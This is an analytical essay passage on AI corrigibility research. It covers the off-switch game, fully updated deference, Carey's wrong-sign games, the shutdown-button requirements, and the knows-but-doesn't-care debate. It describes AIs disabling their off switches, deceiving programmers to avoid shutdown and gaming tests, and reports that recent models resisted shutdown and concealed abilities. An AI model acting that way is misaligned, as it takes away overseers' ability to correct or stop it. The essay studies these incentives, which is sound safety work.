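Alice writes one reward function and then has no further part in the model. The earlier *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human and the robot as two players in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows how to calculate it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

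The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, so it benefits from learning what that reward is, and she benefits from teaching it. The robot learns her desires without adopting them. If she wants coffee in the morning, it learns that she wants coffee but doesn't come to want coffee for itself.

The paper uses paperclips and staples to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If she acted as though the robot weren't there, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot would infer that θ was between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead made one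 of each, her items would be worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but the robot would infer that she valued the two about equally and would make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more.

Someone who wants to be understood may therefore behave differently from someone who only wants to get the job done, and a robot that doesn't account for this will misread her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as though the robot weren't there is not, in general, the best way for a person to teach it. They also proved that the person and the robot always have a best pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current situation and its present beliefs about the reward, so it doesn't have to remember how it formed those beliefs. This makes the best strategies much easier to compute than in a general game where both players have private information, though the calculation can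 still be very hard.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes one of CFAI's central ideas precise, because the human's reward is outside the robot and the robot can be wrong about it. But the robot treats the rest of the model as certain, including the set of possible rewards and the account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Yudkowsky had designed his third layer to deal with mistakes in assumptions like these, and the model has no equivalent.

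### What deferring is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* applies this approach to the question that CFAI began with, whether an AI will let people stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

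Without her, the robot can do no better than act if the action has a positive expected value, and otherwise switch itself off. This is worth max(E[U], 0). If it waits, and she judges correctly, she will let it continue when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and the gain from deferring to her is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because at worst she makes the choice the robot would have made anyway. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

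Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot defers, it gets +1 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, because she stops it. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, a gain of 0.4 over acting at once. More generally, if p is the probability that the action is good and p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1, deferring is worth p, and the gain is 1 − p.

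| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the robot becomes certain, the gain from deferring falls to zero. A robot that is 99 per cent sure still prefers to defer, but would stop doing so if waiting carried a penalty of more than 0.01. The last AI in CFAI's dialogues makes the same comparison when it decides to spend ten seconds asking its programmer.

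The argument requires the human's decision to depend on the value of the action. If she switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to prefer waiting. But she can make some mistakes. Suppose that, in the example, she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth p − e, and the gain from it falls to 1 − p − e. The robot defers only if she is less likely to be wrong about the action than it is. At p = 0.6, her error rate must be below 40 per cent, and at p = 0.99 it must be below 1 per cent.

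Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To analyse such cases, they assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. They found that the gain from deferring is

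σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers more when it is uncertain, if she responds to the action's real value, and less when it is confident, because it then expects to lose more if she overrules it by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped these assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice always depends on five statistics.

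A designer can't make a robot safe simply by making it very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot does the most good when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Extra doubt gives it more reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer their preferences and act on them can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. The advantage shrinks if the robot is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. They suggested that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

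### When the AI has learned all it can

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't. But a capable AI might learn this without deferring. Suppose p is 0.6 and the human is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 0.5. If the AI can disable its switch and study people until it knows whether the action is good before deciding, it gets 0.6 minus whatever value it loses by studying them. If that loss is less than 0.1, it will prefer to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions this possibility in its conclusion and leaves it for later work.

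The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, called its main objection to the Berkeley group's proposal the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has learned everything it can. It can also predict this, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down now in order to act on what it will know later.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that puts the objection to Russell and prints Yudkowsky's answers, gives the example of an AI with three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off, which is strong evidence that blue paperclips were wrong. The AI could switch to one of the other two products, but it would have only a 50 per cent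 chance of choosing correctly. If it made some of each, people would get only half of what they want. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue what they really value. If millions of theories remained instead of two, even a weak connection between people's choices and the AI's eventual goal could make shutdown its best option.

But the AI can refuse to shut down, work out which theory is right, and act on it. In the post's main example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it will never be sure of the colour unless it lets them take over. It asks them their favourite colour, they answer red, and it no longer needs them.

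This AI sincerely wants to know something about people, and they answer it truthfully, but it never doubts that they want paperclips. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, had already given a similar example. Programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can tell it if they are dissatisfied with what it does. The AI would like to know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if they tried to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' mistake was in the instructions for working out what to do, and the AI wasn't uncertain about those.

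The example closely resembles the satisfaction patch in CFAI, which also led an AI to ignore its programmer's objection. But the 2015 paper reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Soares and colleagues still thought the ideal would be an AI that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". They wrote that nobody was close to defining such a system formally, whereas Yudkowsky had believed in 2001 that he could describe one. Soares and colleagues also thought uncertainty about the goal was unlikely to lead to a general solution.

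Giving an AI doubts that it can never resolve doesn't help. If it believes it can learn nothing about the right goal from watching people, it will also learn nothing from their attempt to shut it down, and it will act on the average of the possibilities it still considers. An AI with good reason to defer to people because of what their behaviour reveals can usually learn from that behaviour too.

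Russell replied that the objection assumes a badly designed AI. The paperclip AI refuses to be shut down because its prior, the set of probabilities it was given to start with, makes it certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours. An AI that starts with a broad and weak prior will keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. Russell saw no problem with such an AI wanting to go on observing people if that is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing them might cause harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be certain that people will allow it, so the original argument for deferring applies.

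*The Off-Switch Game* had already accepted that an AI which knows exactly what people want should overrule them when they are about to make a mistake. On this view, we lose nothing if an AI that has really learned our preferences doesn't defer to us. In the example with p = 0.6, an AI that finds out for itself that the action is bad will not take it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that knowing people's preferences perfectly would not always be enough, because people might still know a fact about the world that the AI lacked, and foresee a disaster that it couldn't.

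Russell's reply thus depends on several assumptions. The AI's prior must include what people really want, or something close to it. Its model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences must be good enough that more evidence leads it towards the truth. And people's preferences must be definite enough to learn. Astral Codex Ten points out that people are often mistaken about what they want, or want different things at different times, and that someone has to decide how the AI should interpret this.

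Russell argued that if the AI learned a goal that was only 0.1 per cent different from the correct one, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what the correct goal would have given them, probably far more than they could achieve alone. This follows if the difference is measured by how much people lose, but not if the two goals merely look alike, since an AI's description of what people value could be nearly complete and still leave out something they can't live without.

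Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking once it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on its average estimate. He believed that with any rule for learning human values that anyone could currently write down, this average would be so far from what people value that maximising it would be catastrophic. He agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably far simpler than the values themselves, and that finding such a rule would be progress. An AI with a perfect rule could safely be left in charge, but if the programmers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI would not let them correct that line.

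Russell showed that refusing to defer is harmless in an AI with a sound prior and a sound model of people. Yudkowsky rightly objected that programmers most need to be able to stop an AI when they have failed to give it these. The assistance-game models can't represent a mistake in their own prior, so they can't by themselves show how an AI would help to correct one.

### A wrong sign in the reward function

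In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey constructed games in which an ordinary programming error has this effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute funded his research, and the paper doesn't cite CFAI. In the simplest game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows the value of θ and recommends an action.

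There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have written a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The AI then believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and willing to learn from the human, but nothing it learns about θ can make the safe action look better. In the 5 per cent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, it chooses the risky action and loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

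0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

The people in this game would do better not to switch the AI on. Carey then let the human order a shutdown after the AI chose the risky action but before it did any damage. This option makes no difference, because an AI with the wrong sign calculates no benefit from shutting down and ignores the order.

The game becomes worth playing if the programmers build the AI so that it must obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores her. A working AI yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation in which she can give the order if it can find a way to, and the result is then negative again.

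Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working AI shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the AI would otherwise have received, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It shuts down if avoiding shutdown would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if it could gain slightly, for instance by reusing parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else.

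The theorems about the off-switch game remain true, but they assume the AI draws correct conclusions from its evidence, and an AI with the wrong sign does not. Carey also considered a safeguard from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which the AI follows orders for a while, checks whether its model predicts them accurately, and obeys from then on if the predictions are inaccurate. This safeguard fails if the AI sees a good action and a bad one as the same action. A human might always choose the good one, and the AI would predict her choice perfectly and then carry out the bad one.

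Carey chose the probabilities and rewards to make his point, so they aren't estimates of how often such errors would occur or how much damage they would do. His games show that uncertainty about a goal doesn't protect against a mistake in how the AI represents it. He argued for a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. The AI would also need a slight reason to keep the module and no reason to remove it. He thought it was quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

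### Accepting shutdown without doubting the goal

An AI might also accept correction for reasons that have nothing to do with uncertainty. *Corrigibility* set out five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
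- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third are hard to combine. Suppose the AI earns 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will. It can deceive its programmers, which lowers that reward to 9 but reduces the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If shutting down is worth 0, deception raises its expected reward from 5 to 8.1. If shutting down is worth 100, it will try to make them press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It has no reason to do either only if shutting down is worth 10, the same as continuing. Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all five requirements.

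*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method of turning any goal into a version that accepts updates. The method meets the first three requirements and the last, and an extension deals with building other AIs. According to the paper, the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, and nobody has solved the problem of building one. The transformation doesn't require such an AI, so it could in principle work for one with a badly chosen goal, which is where the AIs in Carey's examples fail.

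*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the AI sees everything. The AI can disable the switch and act, wait for the human, or shut down. Part of its utility depends on whether the switch would still work. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when an AI should ask for human oversight, describes this approach as ranking the AI's values in strict order, without requiring the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences. The programmers must still specify these values correctly, including what counts as a working switch.

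### Recent work on assistance games

In parallel, several papers on assistance games, models in which an AI shares a person's reward but has to learn what it is, have made the conditions for deferring more exact. *The Oversight Game* summarises work by Garber and colleagues, who showed that even an AI that shares people's goals can resist shutdown if it knows something they don't, because it may expect them to stop a good action by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the robot's decision to defer as part of an exchange of information. Its conclusion is similar to that of the toddler example: a robot that is too sure of what someone wants, and knows she is irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off.

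*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI needs incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. An AI with incomplete preferences cannot rank every pair of outcomes. If its utilities are non-Archimedean, some things matter so much that no amount of something else can make up for losing them.

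*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to what an AI learns from watching someone act. Suppose only action X serves one goal best, while X and Y serve another equally well. If both goals are equally likely at first and a person chooses X, the AI should raise the probability of the first goal from one half to two thirds. The probability can't go higher on that evidence, however rational the person is, because someone with the other goal would choose X half the time. The paper's remedy is for the person to choose actions that will teach the AI and for the AI to interpret them as teaching, which is close to the lesson of the paperclips and staples.

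Assistance games have also become much larger than Lavaland. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps people in the building game Minecraft while considering more than 10^400 possible goals. The paper calls AssistanceZero the first scalable method for solving assistance games. The result makes the approach more practical, but Minecraft is still a closed world in which the researchers define the possible goals.

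In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* made an argument close to the one that CFAI began with, that human overrides hinder an AI's pursuit of its goal, whatever that goal is. It concedes that the argument assumes the AI treats its goal as settled, and that the off-switch result is the strongest available reply, but says the reply holds only if the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated and the AI can't get the same information elsewhere. It also considers training an AI to accept correction by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. This might produce a stable habit of deferring that doesn't depend on the AI calculating that deference is worthwhile. Whether the habit would survive in situations unlike those in training remains an open question.

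## What the reversal gave to the knows-but-does-not-care argument

People who hear that a superintelligent machine might do great harm by misreading an instruction often object that a machine so intelligent would know what they meant. The usual reply is that it might know and not care. Set out as an argument, the reply has four premises:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI will work out what its makers meant.
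2. An AI acts on its own goals, and learning what its makers meant doesn't by itself change those goals.
3. An AI will act on its makers' intentions only if the way they built or trained it makes those intentions matter to it.
4. The makers will probably make a mistake in arranging this, and an AI with a mistaken goal has no reason to correct it.

The first three premises show that a capable AI could know what people want and do something else. The conclusion that this is likely depends on the claim that the AI's makers will probably make a lasting mistake.

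### What CFAI said about knowledge and motive

In 2001, Yudkowsky already accepted that knowledge alone does not provide a motive. The third layer of CFAI requires an AI to know that people made it for a purpose, but Yudkowsky wrote that this causal link "doesn't prove that the AI should follow human orders or even a human purpose". An AI that was already looking for its purpose could use the link only to learn where that purpose came from.

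He thought people instinctively want something stronger. They want the programmers' statements to make any goal system Friendly, even one whose code gives it no reason to consider them. He imagined presenting a chain of reasoning to an entirely passive intelligence, one that has no preferences and "just sits and thinks", and finding that it had become Friendly. Friendliness would then grow back even if someone deleted all of it. He called this wanting "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock". He would have accepted one if he could get it, but he did not design the AI to depend on it.

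CFAI therefore separates what an AI can do from what it has decided to do. To make moral judgements as well as people do, an AI needs the ability to learn moral reasoning by examining people, and a prior decision to learn from them. To become something like a human philosopher, it needs the third layer and a decision to examine and correct itself. The programmers had to build in these decisions at the start.

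So Yudkowsky can't have got the premise that knowledge supplies no motive from the failure of CFAI. If he learned it from a change of mind, it was the earlier one, when he stopped expecting any superintelligence to discover morality and follow it. In 2001 he also took for granted that a superintelligence would understand people. He later stopped believing that he had a goal structure that would turn this understanding into a motive and survive his own mistakes. The reversal bears mainly on the premise that an AI's makers will probably get its goal wrong.

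CFAI is only one example, and one bad design doesn't show that a good one is impossible. But it is unusually relevant because it put the makers' intentions at the centre of the AI's goals, whereas most goals used to illustrate the argument, such as maximising happiness, leave those intentions out altogether. Even so, CFAI did not settle whether the AI would pursue what its programmers meant, what they typed or whatever caused their approval.

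### From a goal structure to "no ghost"

In *Ghosts in the Machine*, a June 2008 essay, Yudkowsky answered people who told him that an AI able to change its own source code would simply remove any constraints its programmers had put there. He asked where the decision to remove them would come from. He thought people pictured a ghost inside the machine that looks over the program's instructions and decides whether it likes them. He wrote that "the program is the AI," and that no such ghost exists.

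The same picture can also make people too hopeful. One of the essay's examples is a beginner's program that printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student thought the computer should have put the lines in the right order, since the right answer was obvious. A reader commented that the student had a point, because a functional programming language can handle such lines in any order as long as each variable has only one value. The reader was right, but only because the designers of these languages built in a way to find a workable order. A machine can do what a programmer obviously meant if somebody has written the code to do it.

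The chess computer Deep Blue made better moves than its programmers could have chosen, and every move followed from code they had written. Yudkowsky had hoped that a Friendly AI would surpass its programmers' moral judgement in much the same way, but Deep Blue's programmers could define exactly what it means to win at chess.

CFAI does not contain the mistake in its simplest form, since Yudkowsky never expected an AI to read its code and spontaneously understand its purpose. The 2008 essay also allows an AI's behaviour to depend on what it observes if its programmers build in that dependence, which is how programmers' typed statements were supposed to work. But someone would have had to write the steps by which the AI recognised a "valid" cause or a "normative" human, because, as Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, "everything that seems obvious to you, the ghost will not see" unless its makers know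 how to make it see.

That comparison is an inference. *Ghosts in the Machine* does not mention CFAI, and Yudkowsky presented the essay as a reply to one of the most common first reactions to Friendly AI, not as a lesson from his own failed design.

A passage Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 is better evidence of a connection. Loosemore (2014) quotes it to criticise it in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Yudkowsky considers an AI that wants its programmers to be as satisfied as possible with its code, and warns that it might best achieve this by rewiring their brains. He adds that one could try to code the instruction "Do What I Mean", but "it is possible to mess up that code as well".

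The example of an AI that rewires its programmers also appears in CFAI's dialogues, as the satisfaction patch. In 2001, Yudkowsky followed it with AIs that accepted correction because they judged themselves by their makers' intentions. Ten years later, he followed it with a warning that the code for this could go wrong too. The quoted lines don't mention CFAI, but they suggest that he still saw the problem as he had in 2001 and no longer trusted his solution.

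The slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care" comes from a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who has long been associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote it as a follow-up to *Ghosts in the Machine*, so that link is documented, while any link to CFAI is again an inference. Bensinger considered whether programmers could first build an AI that follows the real meaning of its instructions, then tell it to satisfy their preferences. He thought this would be at least as hard as programming the preferences directly, with an added layer of indirection. The programmers would have to specify in code what it is for a sentence to mean something, which might require them to understand people's beliefs and values in detail anyway. And an AI that understood an instruction perfectly could still carry it out in a way nobody would accept.

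Bensinger also distinguished a superintelligence from the seed AI that grows into it. The superintelligence could tell its programmers how they should have written its goals, but they need to know before it exists. They might try telling the seed to adopt the right goals as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger's answer, quoted by Barnett (2023) in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is that this instruction, too, "has to actually be coded in to the AI". The programmers would have to describe how to recognise the right goals, and the seed would follow a faulty description as closely as a good one, so they could not safely ask it for help with its own safety unless they had already made it safe.

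CFAI had tried to leave much of this job to the AI, which would start from a few sound principles and use them to find the goals it should have had. Bensinger did not discuss CFAI, but he concluded that anyone who found the code to make an AI care reliably about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the whole problem of Friendliness. On this view, causal validity semantics had the right aim but did not provide the code to achieve it.

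The two also differed over what happens to an AI that is only partly right. Yudkowsky expected it to use its sound principles to find the unsound ones. Bensinger thought that a half-good mind editing its own morality was at least as likely to become worse as better. If CFAI was right about this, the AI could correct many of its makers' mistakes, and the argument would lose much of its force. Bensinger supported his view with general points about how complex and fragile human values are, and neither man had experimental evidence to settle the question.

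### Would a competent AI doubt its own goals?

Loosemore thought the machines in these stories contradicted themselves. His main example came from an Institute FAQ, in which an AI programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

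Loosemore based his argument on the limitations such a machine must know it has. Its more abstract concepts may not correspond clearly to anything in the world. Its knowledge can go out of date, its probabilities can be wrong, and a change to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. Limited resources force it to stop some calculations early, and its answer may depend on where it stops. If the programmers tell this machine that a design error has led it to a plan they never intended, it has every reason to believe them. Loosemore wrote that the stories make sense only if it replies "I don't care." He said it must be following a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which makes it treat its conclusions as beyond question even though it knows it makes mistakes. He expected a real AI to notice this contradiction and redesign itself.

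Loosemore also proposed "checking code", a separate part of the program that would compare the AI's goals with what the programmers said they intended. By his account, Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea before objecting that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. This is a good answer to that example, because an AI that must ask first follows a different rule from one that wants to maximise satisfaction. But the programmers would still have to specify what counts as asking, since an AI could ask people it had frightened or misled.

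The online post *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives the standard reply. It agrees that the doctrine would be crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believed in it. It argues that an AI with the goal of making people happy would listen to their protests, update its beliefs, and understand that its programmers now thought the goal was a mistake. The AI would still pursue the goal, because an AI's actions depend on its goals and the beliefs relevant to them. A commenter suggested that the AI treats its goal as infallible but can fully accept that its logic might be wrong.

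The same commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to put people's brains into a particular chemical state. Both this AI and one whose goal is to make people happy in the sense its programmers meant might plan to use a drug.

| What the programmers tell the AI | AI with the chemical goal | AI that wants what they meant |
|---|---|---|
| The drug stops working after a week | Looks for a better drug | Looks for a better drug |
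| A bug makes it overestimate the drug's effect | Checks its estimate | Checks its estimate |
| This isn't what they meant by happiness | Believes them and keeps the plan | Believes them and drops the plan |

The AI with the chemical goal can accept everything on Loosemore's list. It corrects its mistakes about drugs and its own reasoning because those mistakes affect its chances of success. The programmers' last statement is true, but it has no bearing on brain chemistry.

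Loosemore joined the discussion and answered that he had coined the doctrine as a label for exactly this behaviour, in which an AI sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that its plan conflicts with that goal. He agreed that certain planning systems would behave as the stories describe, but they did not worry him because he thought a system that behaved so incoherently throughout its development would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

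This makes good goals almost a condition of high intelligence, and it is the weakest part of Loosemore's case. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and those failures give it constant reasons to correct its beliefs. Wrong goals get no such correction, and an AI that has them may still be an excellent chemist. His claim would be more plausible if the same mechanisms produced both an AI's understanding and its motives, so that a fault in one would show up in the other.

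CFAI supports Loosemore's claim that an AI need not treat its goals as beyond question. Yudkowsky had described an AI that didn't, whose third layer was in effect a very ambitious version of checking code. But he had to add this layer deliberately, because an AI that regards its goals as correct by definition is also consistent. The AI that defended G3 could have known every fact on Loosemore's list and still had no reason to give up G3. Another commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* pointed out that an AI would rewrite a goal for being false only if it had a higher-priority goal of truth. External reference semantics was an attempt to provide something like that goal.

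In the same discussion, Loosemore suggested a fix much like CFAI's. His critics accepted that an AI will revise an instrumental goal, which CFAI calls a subgoal, if the goal stops serving its purpose. So he proposed making friendliness an instrumental goal, under a long and deliberately vague terminal goal that included warnings against going to extremes. Both proposals raise the question of how the AI will interpret whatever is at the top of its goal system. Loosemore didn't much like the fix, since he doubted that goals written as sentences would work at all.

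He preferred what he called a swarm relaxation intelligence, in which a very large number of small elements influence one another until they settle into a state that satisfies most of their constraints. Its motives would arise in the same way as its thoughts, so one wrong goal statement could not ruin everything. He noted in 2014 that the world's roughly seven billion humans were already intelligences of this type, while nobody had come close to building a general intelligence with an explicit logical goal system. Today's language models are not the machine he described, but because they are neural networks, they are closer to it than to CFAI's AI.

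### Language models that act on intent

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it further to behave in ways people approve of, rather than writing its goals as a list of supergoals. Barnett argued that the resulting models should change some minds at the Institute. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote in October 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed people's intent when it differed from their literal words.

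Barnett was interested in how to get a usable judgement from an AI of how good or bad an outcome is, a problem that lies between getting it to understand human values and getting it to care about them. He did not claim that the Institute had expected AIs to misunderstand those values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. An AI that merely understands people's values might lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 would answer when asked, and Barnett expected its successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of the Institute discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

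Defenders of the Institute replied that the argument had always been about making an AI care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. Another reply was that consulting a good judge is easy but does not solve the problem. A few lines of code could phone a random stranger and ask what is good, but this would not make an AI want to act on the answer.

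CFAI, written long before the dispute, already treats wanting to learn Friendliness as a separate problem from learning it. Yudkowsky's side therefore did not invent the distinction between knowing and caring after language models turned out to understand people. But Barnett was criticising later work, which put more weight on specifying values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed" and that a formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. Barnett has a good case that language models make this part of the problem easier, since people can now convey much of what they want without a formal specification.

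One of the Institute's technical agendas, which Barnett quotes, uses an analogy with evolution to explain why it might still be hard to make an AI care. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but keep their own preferences. This seems to count against CFAI's claim that people intuitively trace the validity of their purposes back to their causes, though Yudkowsky could have answered that natural selection, having no real intentions, was never a valid source of purposes.

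In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith points out another difference. Natural selection could not have directed human motives at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. Language models, however, learn very early what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean. Carlsmith accepts that a model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

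This is a strong objection to applying the 2013 argument directly to language models. Bensinger had in mind a seed AI whose makers must fix its goals before it can understand what they mean, and Yudkowsky had feared in 2001 that an AI's moral knowledge might still be nearly useless when it began to improve rapidly. A language model gains much of its understanding first, and developers can use that understanding when they shape its behaviour. But if helping people and obtaining their approval earn the same reward throughout training, a model that fully understands the difference could still learn to pursue either.

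Carlsmith also questions whether the motive has to be exactly right. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term aims could create a worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and reject options such as taking over or resisting shutdown. An image classifier that makes odd mistakes can still be reliable enough to use, and he thinks an AI with somewhat alien motives might be too. This weakens the premise about lasting mistakes, because people could keep correcting an imperfect AI as long as it let them. This approach fits less well with CFAI, since Yudkowsky assumed that the first AI to pass human level would soon be beyond anyone's control. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

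The behaviour of recent models gives each side some support. Carlsmith thinks their good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations somewhat unlike those in training, and he complains that pessimists learn from the bad cases and ignore the good ones. He also reports that models have deceived people, concealed their abilities and resisted shutdown. In his view they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as being helpful or completing a task, rather than for alien long-term goals. But an AI can know and not care without having an alien goal, since one that resists shutdown to finish its work presumably understands that someone wants it to stop.

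An incident like this does not always show whether a model misunderstood the request or understood it and did something else. To find out, an experimenter could ask a model to repair a program whose automatic tests are easier to fool than the fault is to fix, and in the same situation ask it what the user wanted. A model that cheats and thinks the user only wanted the tests to pass has misunderstood. A model that cheats but correctly answers that the user wanted a working program knew this and did not act on it.

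If the model makes the repair, the result is harder to interpret. The model's goal may be to do what the user meant, or it may be to get the user's approval, which the model predicts an honest repair is most likely to win.
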